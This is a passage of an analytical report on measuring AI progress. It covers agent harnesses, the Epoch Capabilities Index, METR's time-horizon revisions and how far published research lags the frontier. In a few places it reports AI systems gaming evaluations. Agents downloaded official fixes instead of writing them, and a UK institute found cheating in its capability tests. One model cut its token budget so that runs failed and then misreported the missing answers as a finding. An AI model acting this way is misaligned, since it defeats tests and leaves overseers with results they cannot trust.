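The small differences in Liu and Han's tests don't contradict this, because the harnesses and models they tested had developed together, on a type of task that developers had worked on for years. A new kind of model has to run in harnesses designed around how the old kind behaved, and on software that doesn't yet fully support it. Epoch AI found that companies hosting open models served newer ones noticeably worse than established ones, with errors and cut-off replies that testers can mistake for failures of the model. MiniMax reported that scores on a tool-use test differed by 23 points between its own programming interface and the standard one.

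Changing the harness can also produce large gains on new kinds of task. On ARC-AGI-3, Wang and colleagues let the agents write their own notes, tools and instructions while they played. Opus 4.8's score rose from 43.3 to 77.5, and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 21.1 to 38.2, with the same limit of 2,000 actions. The agents adapted to the same games they were scored on, so this doesn't produce a harness that works elsewhere. But it shows that a fixed harness can greatly understate a model's ability when the task is unfamiliar enough.

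Errors from poorly suited harnesses matter most to forecasts when training methods change. If a model's first score is too low, the new method looks like a setback, and the correction looks like a sudden acceleration when harnesses are adapted a few months later. METR doubted that a specialised harness would more than double GPT-5's time horizon, which suggests that the error for ordinary releases is roughly a factor of two at most. At the pace METR reported in November 2026, that equals about 3.6 months of progress. An error of that size is tolerable in a forecast for 2028 but serious in a claim about which company is ahead. The error could be larger for a model as different from its predecessors as o1-preview was.

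Launch scores can also be too high. A developer can tune its harness to the benchmark, as Lin and colleagues did openly, and report a gain that customers won't see on other work.

### Should testers have to disclose the harness?

Zhang and colleagues want every agent score to come with a "harness card" that lists the time and step limits, tools, context handling, rules for retrying and stopping, logs, output checks and permissions. They also want testers to run at least two models in two harnesses where possible, to show any interaction between model and harness.

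Some details of the harness are worth knowing, such as whether agents had internet access and when the harness changed. In Liu and Han's early runs, agents had access to the internet, and in 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen runs they fetched the official fix from GitHub. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked the network. Without knowing whether an agent was online, a reader can't tell whether it wrote a fix or downloaded one. Epoch AI notes on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that it significantly upgraded its harness in February 2026. Without that note, a reader might credit the models with any jump in scores at that point.

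Tests with short tasks cost fairly little. Zhang and colleagues' 1,800 attempts cost about $216. At the prices Vals AI recorded, running Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol twice each in two harnesses on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified would cost about $4,900, if the second harness costs as much to run as mini-SWE-agent. That expense would be negligible for a large laboratory but might matter to a university group. Tests with day-long tasks cost far more, and staff also need time to find and fix faults in each new harness.

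Secrecy is a harder objection to answer. Companies compete on their harnesses, and Gundlach and colleagues argue that a powerful harness may need protection much as model weights do, because a thief could use it to improve other models. This is a good reason to keep prompts and code private, but a weak one for withholding the token budget, the tools, the number of attempts or whether the agent had internet access.

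A complete card could also omit a setting that affects the score. The minimum fields that Zhang and colleagues propose don't include the cap on reply length that probably lowered OpenCode's score with Qwen by 8 to 9 points. Popular harnesses have more than two releases a day, so without an exact version number, the harness named on a card soon differs from the one that was tested.

Some testers avoid the problem by using one harness for every model, as the Center for AI Safety does with the simple Terminus-2 harness in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. This makes scores easier to compare but favours models that suit the harness, and the o1-preview case shows how badly a new kind of model can fit. Epoch AI recommends a standard harness to compare models and a leading product to find out what frontier models can do. Forecasters need both scores. If testers also ran each set-up twice,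 as Liu and Han recommend, readers could judge whether the gap between two set-ups' scores was larger than chance would explain, which they can't do from any of the cards.

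## Can old and new systems be compared on one scale?

The simplest way to compare two systems is to run both on the same tasks in the same harness. For systems released several years apart, this is usually impossible because tests have saturated or models have been withdrawn. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, point out that the first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was much more capable. Conversely, o1 and o3 would probably both score close to 100% on WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common-sense reasoning. Benchmarks usually saturate in one to three years, according to Epoch AI.

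An indirect comparison is still possible if some models have taken both the old test and the new one.

### How a shared model links two tests

Exam boards have long had the same problem with students who sat different papers. Their solution, item response theory, puts the ability of the student and the difficulty of the question on one scale:

P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

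For AI systems, θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is the slope, which sets how quickly the chance of success rises with ability. When θ equals b, the chance of success is one half. METR's time-horizon curve has the same form, with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans as the difficulty.

In this invented example, the old model and the new model have no test in common.

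| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50% | not run |
| Middle model | 90% | 20% |
| New model | not run | 80% |

Suppose that both tests have a slope of 1, and set the difficulty of the easy test at 0.

1. The old model scores 50% on the easy test, so its ability is also 0.
2. The middle model scores 90% on the easy test. Its ability is ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.2.
3. The middle model scores 20% on the hard test, which puts it 1.4 units below that test's difficulty. The difficulty is therefore 3.6.
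4. The new model scores 80% on the hard test, 1.4 units above the difficulty, so its ability is 5.0.

The new model is 5 units above the old one. The formula also predicts that the new model would score 99% on the easy test and the old one 3% on the hard test, so running the missing tests would add little.

Any error in the middle model's scores changes this result. If a better harness had raised its score on the hard test from 20% to 30%, the hard test would look easier, and the new model's estimated ability would drop from 5.0 to 4.4 even though its own score hadn't changed. The slope has a larger effect, since a slope of 0.5 on the hard test would widen the gap between the middle and new models from 2.8 units to 5.5. One shared model isn't enough to determine the slope, so a reliable link needs several models with middling scores on each test.

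### How the Epoch Capabilities Index is built

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies this formula to a benchmark's average score, because results for individual questions often aren't available. Ho and colleagues started with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible combinations. They then searched for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced those scores. The calculation uses no release dates or compute figures, so a trend over time can't simply come from assuming that newer or larger models are better. By June 2026 the index drew on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

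Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the current version, which gives each model a single score and a range of plausible values. Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores fall between 10% and 90%, since scores near 0% or 100% carry little information. The scale's units are arbitrary, so a model that scores 150 isn't 15% more capable than one that scores 130. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, whereas GPT-5 scored about 2.65 on the original paper's scale.

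Benchmarks differ a lot in slope, which is how quickly scores rise as models become more capable. WeirdML and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, have the same estimated difficulty, but raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and only 13 on ARC-AGI. A forecaster who compared raw gains over that range would think models were improving much faster at ARC-AGI than at WeirdML.

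The index can't correct for differences in how testers ran the models. Epoch runs some of the benchmarks itself in a consistent set-up and takes the other results from outside sources, which generally don't use the same harness for every model. Ho and colleagues left out harnesses built for a single benchmark and used the highest score when a model had results from several settings. This avoids the most extreme cases described in the previous section, but ordinary differences between harnesses remain.

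Recent scores are also provisional. Few models do well on the newest benchmarks, so Ho and colleagues think the index probably overestimates how hard those benchmarks are. Epoch refits the whole index as results arrive, so a model's score can change even if the model has not. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, while Mantell and Stewart (2026) gave it 166 in *The Epoch Brief* in October. The difference is most likely due to a refit, so a two-point gap between scores from different editions of the index means very little.

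Finally, the distances between models depend on the assumed shape of the curve. A different S-shaped curve could fit the scores about as well and rank the models in nearly the same order, but space them differently. So the index is better evidence that one model is ahead of another than that two gains were the same size.

### Can one number describe a model?

Using one ability score per model across all benchmarks makes sense only if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, which they mostly do. Epoch AI compared how 15 benchmarks ranked the same models and found an average correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The median correlation was roughly 0.7 to 0.8, both within fields such as mathematics and coding and between them. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, Ho and colleagues' formula explained an average of 81% of the variation in scores.

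These figures come from models of very different strength, though. A 2025 model beats a 2022 model at almost everything. Among models released within a few months of each other, differences in overall ability are small and each developer's priorities matter more. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models tended to score above the index's predictions on SWE-bench Verified and below them on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models showed the reverse.

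Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for some fields. *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the software and mathematics versions keep each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index but recalculate each model's ability using only the benchmarks in that field. In Lee's comparison, GPT-6 Astra leads Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index but trails it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. GPT-6 Astra scores 170 on mathematics.

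A high score on the index also doesn't guarantee acceptable results on work that no program can grade. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. Staff graded the work against the requirements they apply to one another's work, and the score is the share of requirements met. In October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%. Hong and colleagues count that as a failure, because a manager would have rejected or revised every piece. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the token budget so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then reported the missing answers as a finding about the models.

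In a later round, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. None met Epoch's standard for employees, not even the two that lead the ECI.

The October round of this work had only 11 tasks, so one or two bad results could move an average score by several points. Scores from different rounds also aren't strictly comparable, because the set of tasks changes. For example, Epoch dropped a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Still, the models' trouble with this work fits other evidence. The index consists mostly of automatically marked tasks, and METR has also found that agents do substantially worse when graders judge the work as a whole instead of running tests on it.

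A single number is more likely to mislead when comparing current models than when comparing models released years apart. In a hypothetical case, two models tie on the index, but one scores 65% on a set of hand-graded tasks and the other 80%. That difference would be worth about 10 ECI points if the tasks had WeirdML's slope, and about 4 if they had ARC-AGI's. An error of that size is tolerable in comparisons across years. GPT-6 Astra is 36 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet in Lee's figures, and no plausible amount of specialisation would reverse that order. Between two current models, though, the same error is large enough to hide which one is better for a particular job.

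### What happened when METR changed its tasks

Because each system has its own curve, METR can compare time horizons without a chain of shared models. In principle, it can place a 2023 model and a 2026 model on the same scale even if they never attempted the same task. But the result depends on the choice of tasks, as METR found when it revised its suite in January 2026.

In the revision, called Time Horizon 1.1, METR added 73 tasks and removed 15, increasing the suite from 170 tasks to 228. It also corrected the description, the human time or both for 53 others. Most of the removals and corrections dealt with confusing instructions, faulty scoring or tasks that a model could pass by cheating. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The table shows the 50% time horizon in minutes for six of the 14 models that METR re-estimated.

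| Model | Old suite | New suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Most of the new estimates lie within the old confidence intervals, which were very wide. (The November 2023 version of GPT-4 is just outside, at 3.6 minutes against an old lower limit of 4.0.) But the estimates fell for the oldest models and rose for the newer ones, which makes progress look faster. On the old suite, GPT-5's horizon is 16 times that of the November 2023 GPT-4, or four doublings. On the new suite it is 59 times as long, or nearly six doublings. The two models came out 21 months apart, so the implied doubling time falls from 5.2 months to 3.6. Comparing GPT-4's figure from the old suite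 with GPT-5's from the new one gives a ratio of 25, which is wrong for both suites.

When METR revised its task suite, its estimate of the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for models released since 2024. The confidence interval for the old 165-day figure ran from 129 to 211 days, so 131 is just inside it. However, that interval allows for a completely new set of tasks, and the revised suite kept 155 of the 170 old ones. The shift is therefore more worrying than it would be if every task had been replaced. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for selecting them.

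The doubling time for the whole period since 2019 stayed at 196 days. METR didn't rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 and reused their old estimates, so the early end of the trend couldn't have moved. The unchanged doubling time is therefore weaker evidence of stability than it would be if METR had rerun those models.

At the same time, METR switched from its own platform, Vivaria, to the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect. To separate the effects of the two changes, it ran five models on the old tasks with both platforms. GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes on Vivaria and 6.0 on Inspect, and o3's was 94 minutes on Vivaria and 78 on Inspect. Both models had significantly higher success rates on Vivaria, probably because its harness suited them slightly better. The other three showed no significant difference, though Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimated horizon was 122 minutes on Vivaria and 164 on Inspect.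 On the new tasks, three models had nearly the same horizons on both platforms.

METR concludes that the platform explains a fairly small share of the changes. The result for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 directly supports this. METR tested that model on the new tasks with the old platform, so the move to Inspect can't have caused its 35% drop.

The new suite is probably better. It has twice as many long tasks, and the upper limit of Opus 4.5's confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But a forecaster who had used the old doubling time to predict when agents would reach month-long tasks would have had to shorten the predicted wait by about a fifth, even though no new model had appeared.

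### How much depends on the analysis

The estimates also change if METR analyses the same tasks and results differently. METR tested several analysis choices in its March 2026 note. Most of them affect the newest models more than the old ones, so the errors don't cancel out in a comparison of the two.

The clearest example was a mistake in METR's calculation, which penalized steep curves until March. According to METR, the penalty tended to lower the 50% horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, which exaggerated the gap between them. Removing it cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

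Other choices are a matter of judgement, and Claude Opus 4.6 shows how much they can matter. Its standard estimate was 12 hours.

- **The curve.** METR tried a version in which all models share one slope. It was the best of the alternatives at predicting results on tasks that METR had left out of the fit, and it puts Opus 4.6 at a little over 8 hours.
- **Public tasks.** About 15% of the tasks are public, so models could have met them in training. Without them, the horizon falls to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference comes from five research-engineering tasks. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them, and METR suspects that the model is simply good at that kind of problem.
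- **Human times.** Only about 80% of individual timed attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and for expert estimates the factor is four. The tasks with the longest recorded times are therefore likely to include many overestimates. A rough correction lowers the horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes.

Correcting the human times and dropping the public tasks together gives 5 hours 20 minutes. METR warns against relying on any of these exact figures and considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than all the analytical choices.

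These differences matter a lot for judging what Opus 4.6 can do in a working day, but less for measuring three years of progress. From the March 2023 GPT-4's 3.5 minutes, it takes 7.7 doublings to reach 12 hours and 6.5 to reach 5 hours 20 minutes. At one doubling every 131 days, that difference is about five months of progress.

### Models that change or disappear

METR could correct the penalty for old models because it had kept the results of their runs, but it needed access to the models to test them on new tasks. The March 2023 GPT-4 and o1-preview are on the current scale only because the new tasks were ready in time for METR to test both models shortly before OpenAI withdrew them. For models such as GPT-3, METR will probably have only the old estimates.

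A hosted model can also change while its name stays the same. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of the model OpenAI served as GPT-4. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. The share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. The second drop reflects a change in formatting more than a loss of programming ability, but the June version would still have scored much lower on a benchmark that ran the raw output.

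Developers have since made dated versions common, so a tester can show which weights produced a score by naming the version, but the developer can still retire the model. Anthropic's policy in 2025 was to give customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model. METR needs one to two weeks for an evaluation, so 60 days is enough if the new test already exists, but not if someone designs it a year later. In November 2025, Anthropic also promised to preserve the weights of its public models for as long as the company exists, which makes later testing possible, but only if Anthropic allows it.

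Open-weight models are the exception, because anyone who keeps the files can run them on tests created after their release. If testers ran the same few open models on every new benchmark, those models could serve as the middle model in the example above for years. They would have to cover a wide range of ability, since a model stops being useful for comparison once its scores get close to zero or 100%.

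## How far behind current systems is published research?

Anyone who judges AI by published papers is mostly judging models that developers have already replaced. When a typical paper appears, the best model in it is about 15 ECI points behind the best one available, or around 14 months of progress at recent rates. It is much less clear how far behind that model was when the researchers tested it.

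### The distance in ability

Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, measured how far published research lags behind current systems in medicine, law, coding, education and other fields. They searched OpenAlex, a database of scholarly work, for papers on language models dated between January 2022 and April 2026. Of the 112,303 records they found, they kept the 18,574 that tested a named model on a practical task and reported a numerical result. They used DeepSeek-V4-Flash to read the records, mostly from titles and abstracts, and checked its output against a sample they coded by hand.

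The best model tested in each paper was a median of 10.45 ECI points behind the best model available to the public at the time of the test, across the 12,668 papers for which both models had ECI scores. The frontier rose by about 12.5 points a year over this period, so the median gap is about ten months of progress. About one paper in six tested the frontier model itself, and a quarter were more than 16 points behind.

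The gap grows by about 4 points with each year of publication, because the models in papers improve more slowly than the frontier. But the growth has been uneven, with a median gap of 12.6 points for papers from 2023, 2.2 for 2024 and 14.0 from 2025 onwards. In 2024, the most commonly tested model was GPT-4, which was still close to the frontier. A linear trend of 4 points a year therefore fits the period poorly and is a weak basis for predicting the gap in 2028.

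### The missing dates

Only 18.4% of the full texts that Gringras and Salahshoor could analyse give a test date. For the rest, they assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. The table shows how much the results depend on this assumption.

| Assumed delay between test and publication | Median gap (ECI points) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
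| None | 14.8 | 6.0 |
| 90 days | 12.6 | 5.1 |
| 180 days | 10.5 | 4.1 |
| 270 days | 7.7 | 3.1 |
| 365 days | 3.8 | 1.8 |

In the 746 papers that state a testing date and have a scored model, the median gap is only 3.52 points, or a little over three months of progress. This is close to the table's figure for a one-year delay, so researchers may take longer to publish than Gringras and Salahshoor assumed. But papers with dates aren't a random sample. Dates appear in 28% of medical papers and 5% of coding papers. The available full texts also come disproportionately from 2023 and 2024, and gaps were smallest in 2024. Researchers who record the date may also be more careful to choose a current model. With the present data, the typical gap at the time of testing could plausibly be from about 3 to 10 points.

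This problem affects readers less. The top row of the table is for no delay, so for nearly all papers it gives the gap on the day of publication, whenever the test took place. For someone who reads the paper a year later, the gap is roughly 12 points larger.

A second assumption raises the estimate. In 1,897 papers, the best model is identified only as "ChatGPT", which Gringras and Salahshoor count as GPT-3.5 Turbo from June 2023. The full text names the actual model in 189 of these papers, and the assumption made the gap too large in 119 of them and too small in none. Excluding every paper that mentions an unversioned ChatGPT lowers the median gap to 7.5 points. The median gap is positive under every assumption they tried and on two other scales of ability, so the existence of a gap is much more certain than its size.

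### Old models, cheaper siblings and missing settings

Gringras and Salahshoor distinguish three ways a paper can fall short of the frontier. It may test an old model. GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and was still most often the best model tested in papers from early 2026. A paper may also test a cheaper, weaker model when a better one is available, such as GPT-4o mini instead of GPT-4o. Or it may not report settings that strongly affect the score.

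The sibling comparison covers 4,014 papers in which a better model from the same family was available and had come out within 90 days of the tested one. The median difference was 12.6 points, but this figure depends heavily on one release date. In 2,588 of the papers, the pair was GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, whose listed releases are exactly 90 days apart. OpenAI dates GPT-4 one day earlier, which puts those pairs outside the 90-day window and lowers the median to 8.5. The calculation also leaves out every paper whose model had no better sibling, so it measures how much ability these researchers gave up, not how often researchers choose a cheaper model.

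The evidence on whether papers report model settings is stronger, because it doesn't depend on dates or scores. Among 524 full texts on models that can reason, 21.2% report whether reasoning was on, while the share in abstracts is 2.2%. Only 5.6% of full texts on models that can use tools report whether the model had any. Reasoning roughly tripled V4-Pro's score on the competition problems described earlier, so a score is hard to interpret when the paper omits this setting.

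Abstracts often hide these details by generalising. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw a conclusion about "AI" or language models as a class, and the odds of this rise by 23% a year. In their hypothetical example, researchers test GPT-4o mini on clinical diagnosis with a plain prompt, no tools and no web search. The abstract concludes that language models fail at the task, and a newspaper then reports that AI fails at it. Not all of the 52.5% are mistaken, since the figure includes papers that test many leading models, which supports a general conclusion fairly well.

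In fields where a comparison with people was expected, 8.9% of papers had all three of the problems scored: they tested a model at least 12 points behind, used a weak or unreported set-up, and drew a general conclusion without comparing the model with people. A looser definition raises the share to 36.8%. Papers with positive conclusions tested models about as far behind as papers that reported failures.

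None of this shows that the papers' results are wrong. Gringras and Salahshoor make this point themselves, and they didn't repeat any of the tests on newer models. Correct results about GPT-3.5 remain correct for that model, and some also hold for its successors.

### How long researchers keep using a model

Researchers also use language models as tools, for example to classify documents or extract data. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) tracked 62 models through 108,514 papers that cited them between 2019 and 2025. Trišović used GPT-4.1-mini to classify each citation from the surrounding sentences, and found that about 22,500 of the papers had used a model in their methods rather than only mentioning it.

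Trišović counted the papers that used each model in each year, divided by the count in its best year, and fitted a curve:

u(τ) = b₀ + b₁τ + b₂τ²

Here τ is the model's age in years and u is its use. If b₂ is negative, use rises and then falls, with a peak at τ* = −b₁/(2b₂). The lifespan is the time for which the curve stays above half its peak height, u_max:

lifespan = 2 · √(u_max / (2|b₂|))

For a curve that peaks at 1, the average b₂ for models from 2019 (−0.06) gives a lifespan of 5.8 years, while the average for models from 2023 (−0.45) gives 2.1 years. Across 57 models, the time to peak fell by 27%, and the lifespan by 23%, for every year later that a model came out. Over four release years, this shortens the time to peak by 72%. Release year predicted both measures better than a model's size, design or openness did.

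Trišović's exclusion of models whose use is still rising can't explain most of this trend. Those models have no peak to measure, and leaving them out could remove the ones that contradict the trend. But she excluded only three models for this reason, one of them from 2023. If models from 2023 still took four years to peak, nearly all of them would have been rising in 2025, and she would have excluded them.

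The short record of recent models is a bigger problem. Models from 2023 have only three yearly counts each, and a curve of this kind passes exactly through any three points, so one low count in 2025 is enough to create a peak. The data come from a February 2026 snapshot, and any late-2025 papers missing from it would have lowered the 2025 counts. When Trišović required at least three years of observation after release, the 27% fell to 23.5%, and with four years it fell to 17.9%. The trend remains, but about a third of it depends on the newest models.

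Lifespan estimates are also less reliable for models whose use hasn't yet fallen to half its peak. At least nine models from before 2022 were still above that level in 2025, including RoBERTa, a 2019 model, at 79% of its peak. Their estimated lifespans depend on when the fitted curve predicts they will fall to half.

The trend could also reflect a single wave of much better models displacing everything older at about the same time. Use peaked after 4.0 years for models from 2019, 3.4 for 2020, 2.9 for 2021, 2.0 for 2022 and 1.5 for 2023, which puts all five peaks between about the start of 2023 and the middle of 2024. A single wave would produce roughly this pattern, and time to peak would shrink with each release year even if there were no lasting trend towards shorter lives. Only data on models released after 2023 could settle the question, and Trišović's sample has none. If the 27% trend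 continued, models from 2026 would peak after about seven months, but the data don't support a forecast that precise.

Commercial users switch models much faster. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reports that the half-life of a model was about six weeks in data from Vercel, a web hosting company. Most of the AI traffic Vercel recorded went to models less than two months old. A company can often change models by editing a setting, while a researcher who changes models mid-study may have to start again.

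### Why research lags

The missing test dates also make it hard to identify the main cause of the gap. Under the 180-day assumption, roughly 10 of the 15 points separating the systems at publication already existed when the researchers ran their tests, so cost, access and the choice of model would matter most. If the papers with stated dates are typical, only 3 or 4 points existed by then, and most of the gap arose during analysis, writing and peer review. Gringras and Salahshoor don't estimate how much each cause contributes.

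Peer review adds some delay. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* describes an Oxford study of people who asked GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ for health advice. When the article came out in February 2026, ChatGPT had already moved on to GPT-5.2. The median gap at testing is also much larger for journal papers (12.6 points) than for preprints (2.9 points). But Gringras and Salahshoor assume the same 180-day delay before publication for both, although a preprint can go online as soon as it is finished. This probably makes preprints look more current than they are, which may explain part of the difference.

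*The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) uses 11,628 records to measure the time from the release of the newest model a paper names to the paper's publication. The average rose from four months in early 2023 to eighteen in mid-2026. Some of the increase is automatic, because a model that receives no updates gets three months older every quarter. If researchers had kept using the 2023 mix of models, the average would have reached almost 33 months, so their moves to newer models prevented a little over half of the increase that would otherwise have occurred.

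Randomised trials were much further behind, with a median of 21 months compared with 3 for preprints. Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute this to the choice of model rather than the slowness of trials, because the difference disappears among studies of model families that have had a release since the start of 2024. This argument is weak. They date each family by its latest release before publication, so a trial that tested an early GPT-4 and took two years to appear is treated as if it had tested a later version. A trial that began with GPT-3.5 in 2023 also ends up among the discontinued families partly because it was slow. The comparison includes only 22 trials.

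Cost and access probably matter too, though neither study measures them. Gringras and Salahshoor suggest that academics who can't afford paid access may use older, free models instead.

Some researchers stay with an old model because they need a fixed version. A trial, for example, normally keeps its treatment the same throughout. A group that has validated a method on one model has to validate it again on the next, and Trišović notes that this burden is heaviest for poorly funded researchers. Downloaded open weights never change, so a researcher who values reproducibility may reasonably prefer an older open model to a newer closed one.

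### What the remedies would fix

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item reporting checklist called VERSIO-AI. Journals would reject without review any paper that omits any of three items: the exact model version, the kind of claim it makes (such as one about the frontier or one tier of models), and whether reasoning was on. Reporting all three takes about two sentences. The test date is on the full list but is not one of the three, although the checklist's separate specification makes it compulsory. It should be compulsory, because missing dates are the main reason for the uncertainty in their own headline figure.

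A checklist would let readers see which system a study tested, but it wouldn't make the result more current. Checklists also need enforcement. Guidelines for clinical trials of AI already recommend reporting the version, yet Bin Tareaf and colleagues found a version or equivalent detail in only half of randomised trials. The true share is probably higher, because they searched only titles and abstracts. Ko and colleagues, whose audit Gringras and Salahshoor cite, found a model version in 96.9% of 159 papers in leading medical journals, but a query date in only 50.9%.

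It would be even easier for researchers to include the test date in their claims. They could write in an abstract that GPT-4o mini, tested in March 2026 without tools, missed a third of diagnoses, instead of writing that language models can't diagnose. This would fix the overgeneralising and give journalists an accurate claim to repeat, but a doctor still wouldn't know from it whether the current model does better.

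Test code that others can rerun would help show how far published research is behind current systems. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, tested 50 published findings on 20 more recent models, which is practical only when the original prompts and scoring are available. They put the work straight online, and Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, comments that months of peer review would probably have made it stale.

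Sharing code isn't always enough, though. An American company had AI agents try to reproduce papers from ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. According to *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026), the agents reproduced more than 40% of the claims in only 34 of the 92 papers that had at least five checkable claims. The agents may have caused some of the failures, but others came from missing files and incompatible software versions. Four papers relied on models that are no longer available, so no one can repeat those experiments exactly. Their code could still test a newer model, but that would answer a different question. Code alone also can't rerun a study like Oxford's, which needs new human participants.

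Funded access would let academics test the best model instead of a cheaper version, and at several effort settings. It wouldn't shorten the time from test to publication. If most of the gap arises in that period, readers would notice little improvement, so funders should find out when researchers run their tests before expecting much from funded access.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest designing trials so that the model can be replaced while they run. A trial could test whether doctors diagnose better with a current model than without one, and switch to newer models on dates fixed in advance. Its result would be an average over several models, so the researchers would have to record which model each doctor used and recruit enough doctors to detect differences between the models.

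Literature reviews lag further behind current systems than the papers they cover. Park, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Help Uncover Insights about LLMs?*, used a language model to find new papers and extract their results into a dataset, which cut the work of surveying papers and extracting data by more than 93%. Regular updates could keep a review current with the literature, but it would still lag behind the frontier because few tests of the newest models have been published.

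## Which findings about older systems still hold?

Most published results describe models that developers have since replaced, but some are still good evidence about current systems. GPT-4 showed that language models can answer most questions on a medical exam correctly, and later models can do it too. Its failures at long agent tasks are weaker evidence about current systems, because the training or harness of the time often caused them.

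### Successes and failures

A success shows that at least one combination of weights, harness and settings can do the task. But a failure with one combination doesn't rule out success with another prompt or a larger budget. For example, METR greatly improved o1-preview's results with four days of changes to the harness.

How much a failure proves depends on how hard the tester tried. Suppose a tester starts with even odds that a model has some ability, and a model without it never passes. If the model has the ability, a thorough test reveals it 90% of the time and a hasty one 40%. After a failure on the thorough test, the chance that the model has the ability drops to 9%. After a failure on the hasty test, it is still 38%. A pass on either test shows that the model has the ability. Repeating the hasty test doesn't make up for the lack of effort, because a hundred failures in a row put the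 success rate below about 3% only for that prompt, harness and budget.

However, a pass shows that a model has an ability only if the model didn't cheat. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. If a model without the ability could pass the hasty test by cheating 10% of the time, a model that passed would still have a 20% chance of lacking the ability.

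If an older model could genuinely do a task, later models usually can too, because developers keep training for abilities that customers want. *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024) compared o1-preview, using a plain prompt, with GPT-4, using an elaborate one, on nine medical benchmarks. o1-preview scored higher on eight, but on the ninth, a test of clinical knowledge, it scored 93.6% to GPT-4's 95.8%. Larger regressions do happen, such as GPT-4's drop on prime numbers in 2023.

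Some findings are about how people use AI or how a training mechanism works, rather than about ability. The first kind may last as long as people's habits do, and the second as long as developers use the mechanism. For example, a model trained with the group-relative update learns nothing from a question when all its answers get the same reward. This follows from the formula, so it holds for any model trained this way. The measured effect of a training method is less likely to hold for other models. Cheng and colleagues found that the same mathematics training had different side effects in Qwen and Gemma models.

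### METR's developer trials

Between February and June 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with experienced open-source developers. The developers chose tasks from their own projects and recorded how long each one took, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new recruits took an estimated 4% less time with AI (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

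METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably discouraged others. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

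Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can change the result a lot. If a developer has eight tasks that each take 5 hours without AI and 4.5 with it, and two that each take 20 hours without AI and 2 with it, AI cuts the total from 80 hours to 40. If the developer submits only the eight shorter tasks, the measured saving is 10% instead of 50%.

The 19% figure is therefore a poor guide to current tools, but the second trial doesn't provide a reliable replacement. METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the increase. The trial's design also works less well now, because it needs people who are willing to work without AI.

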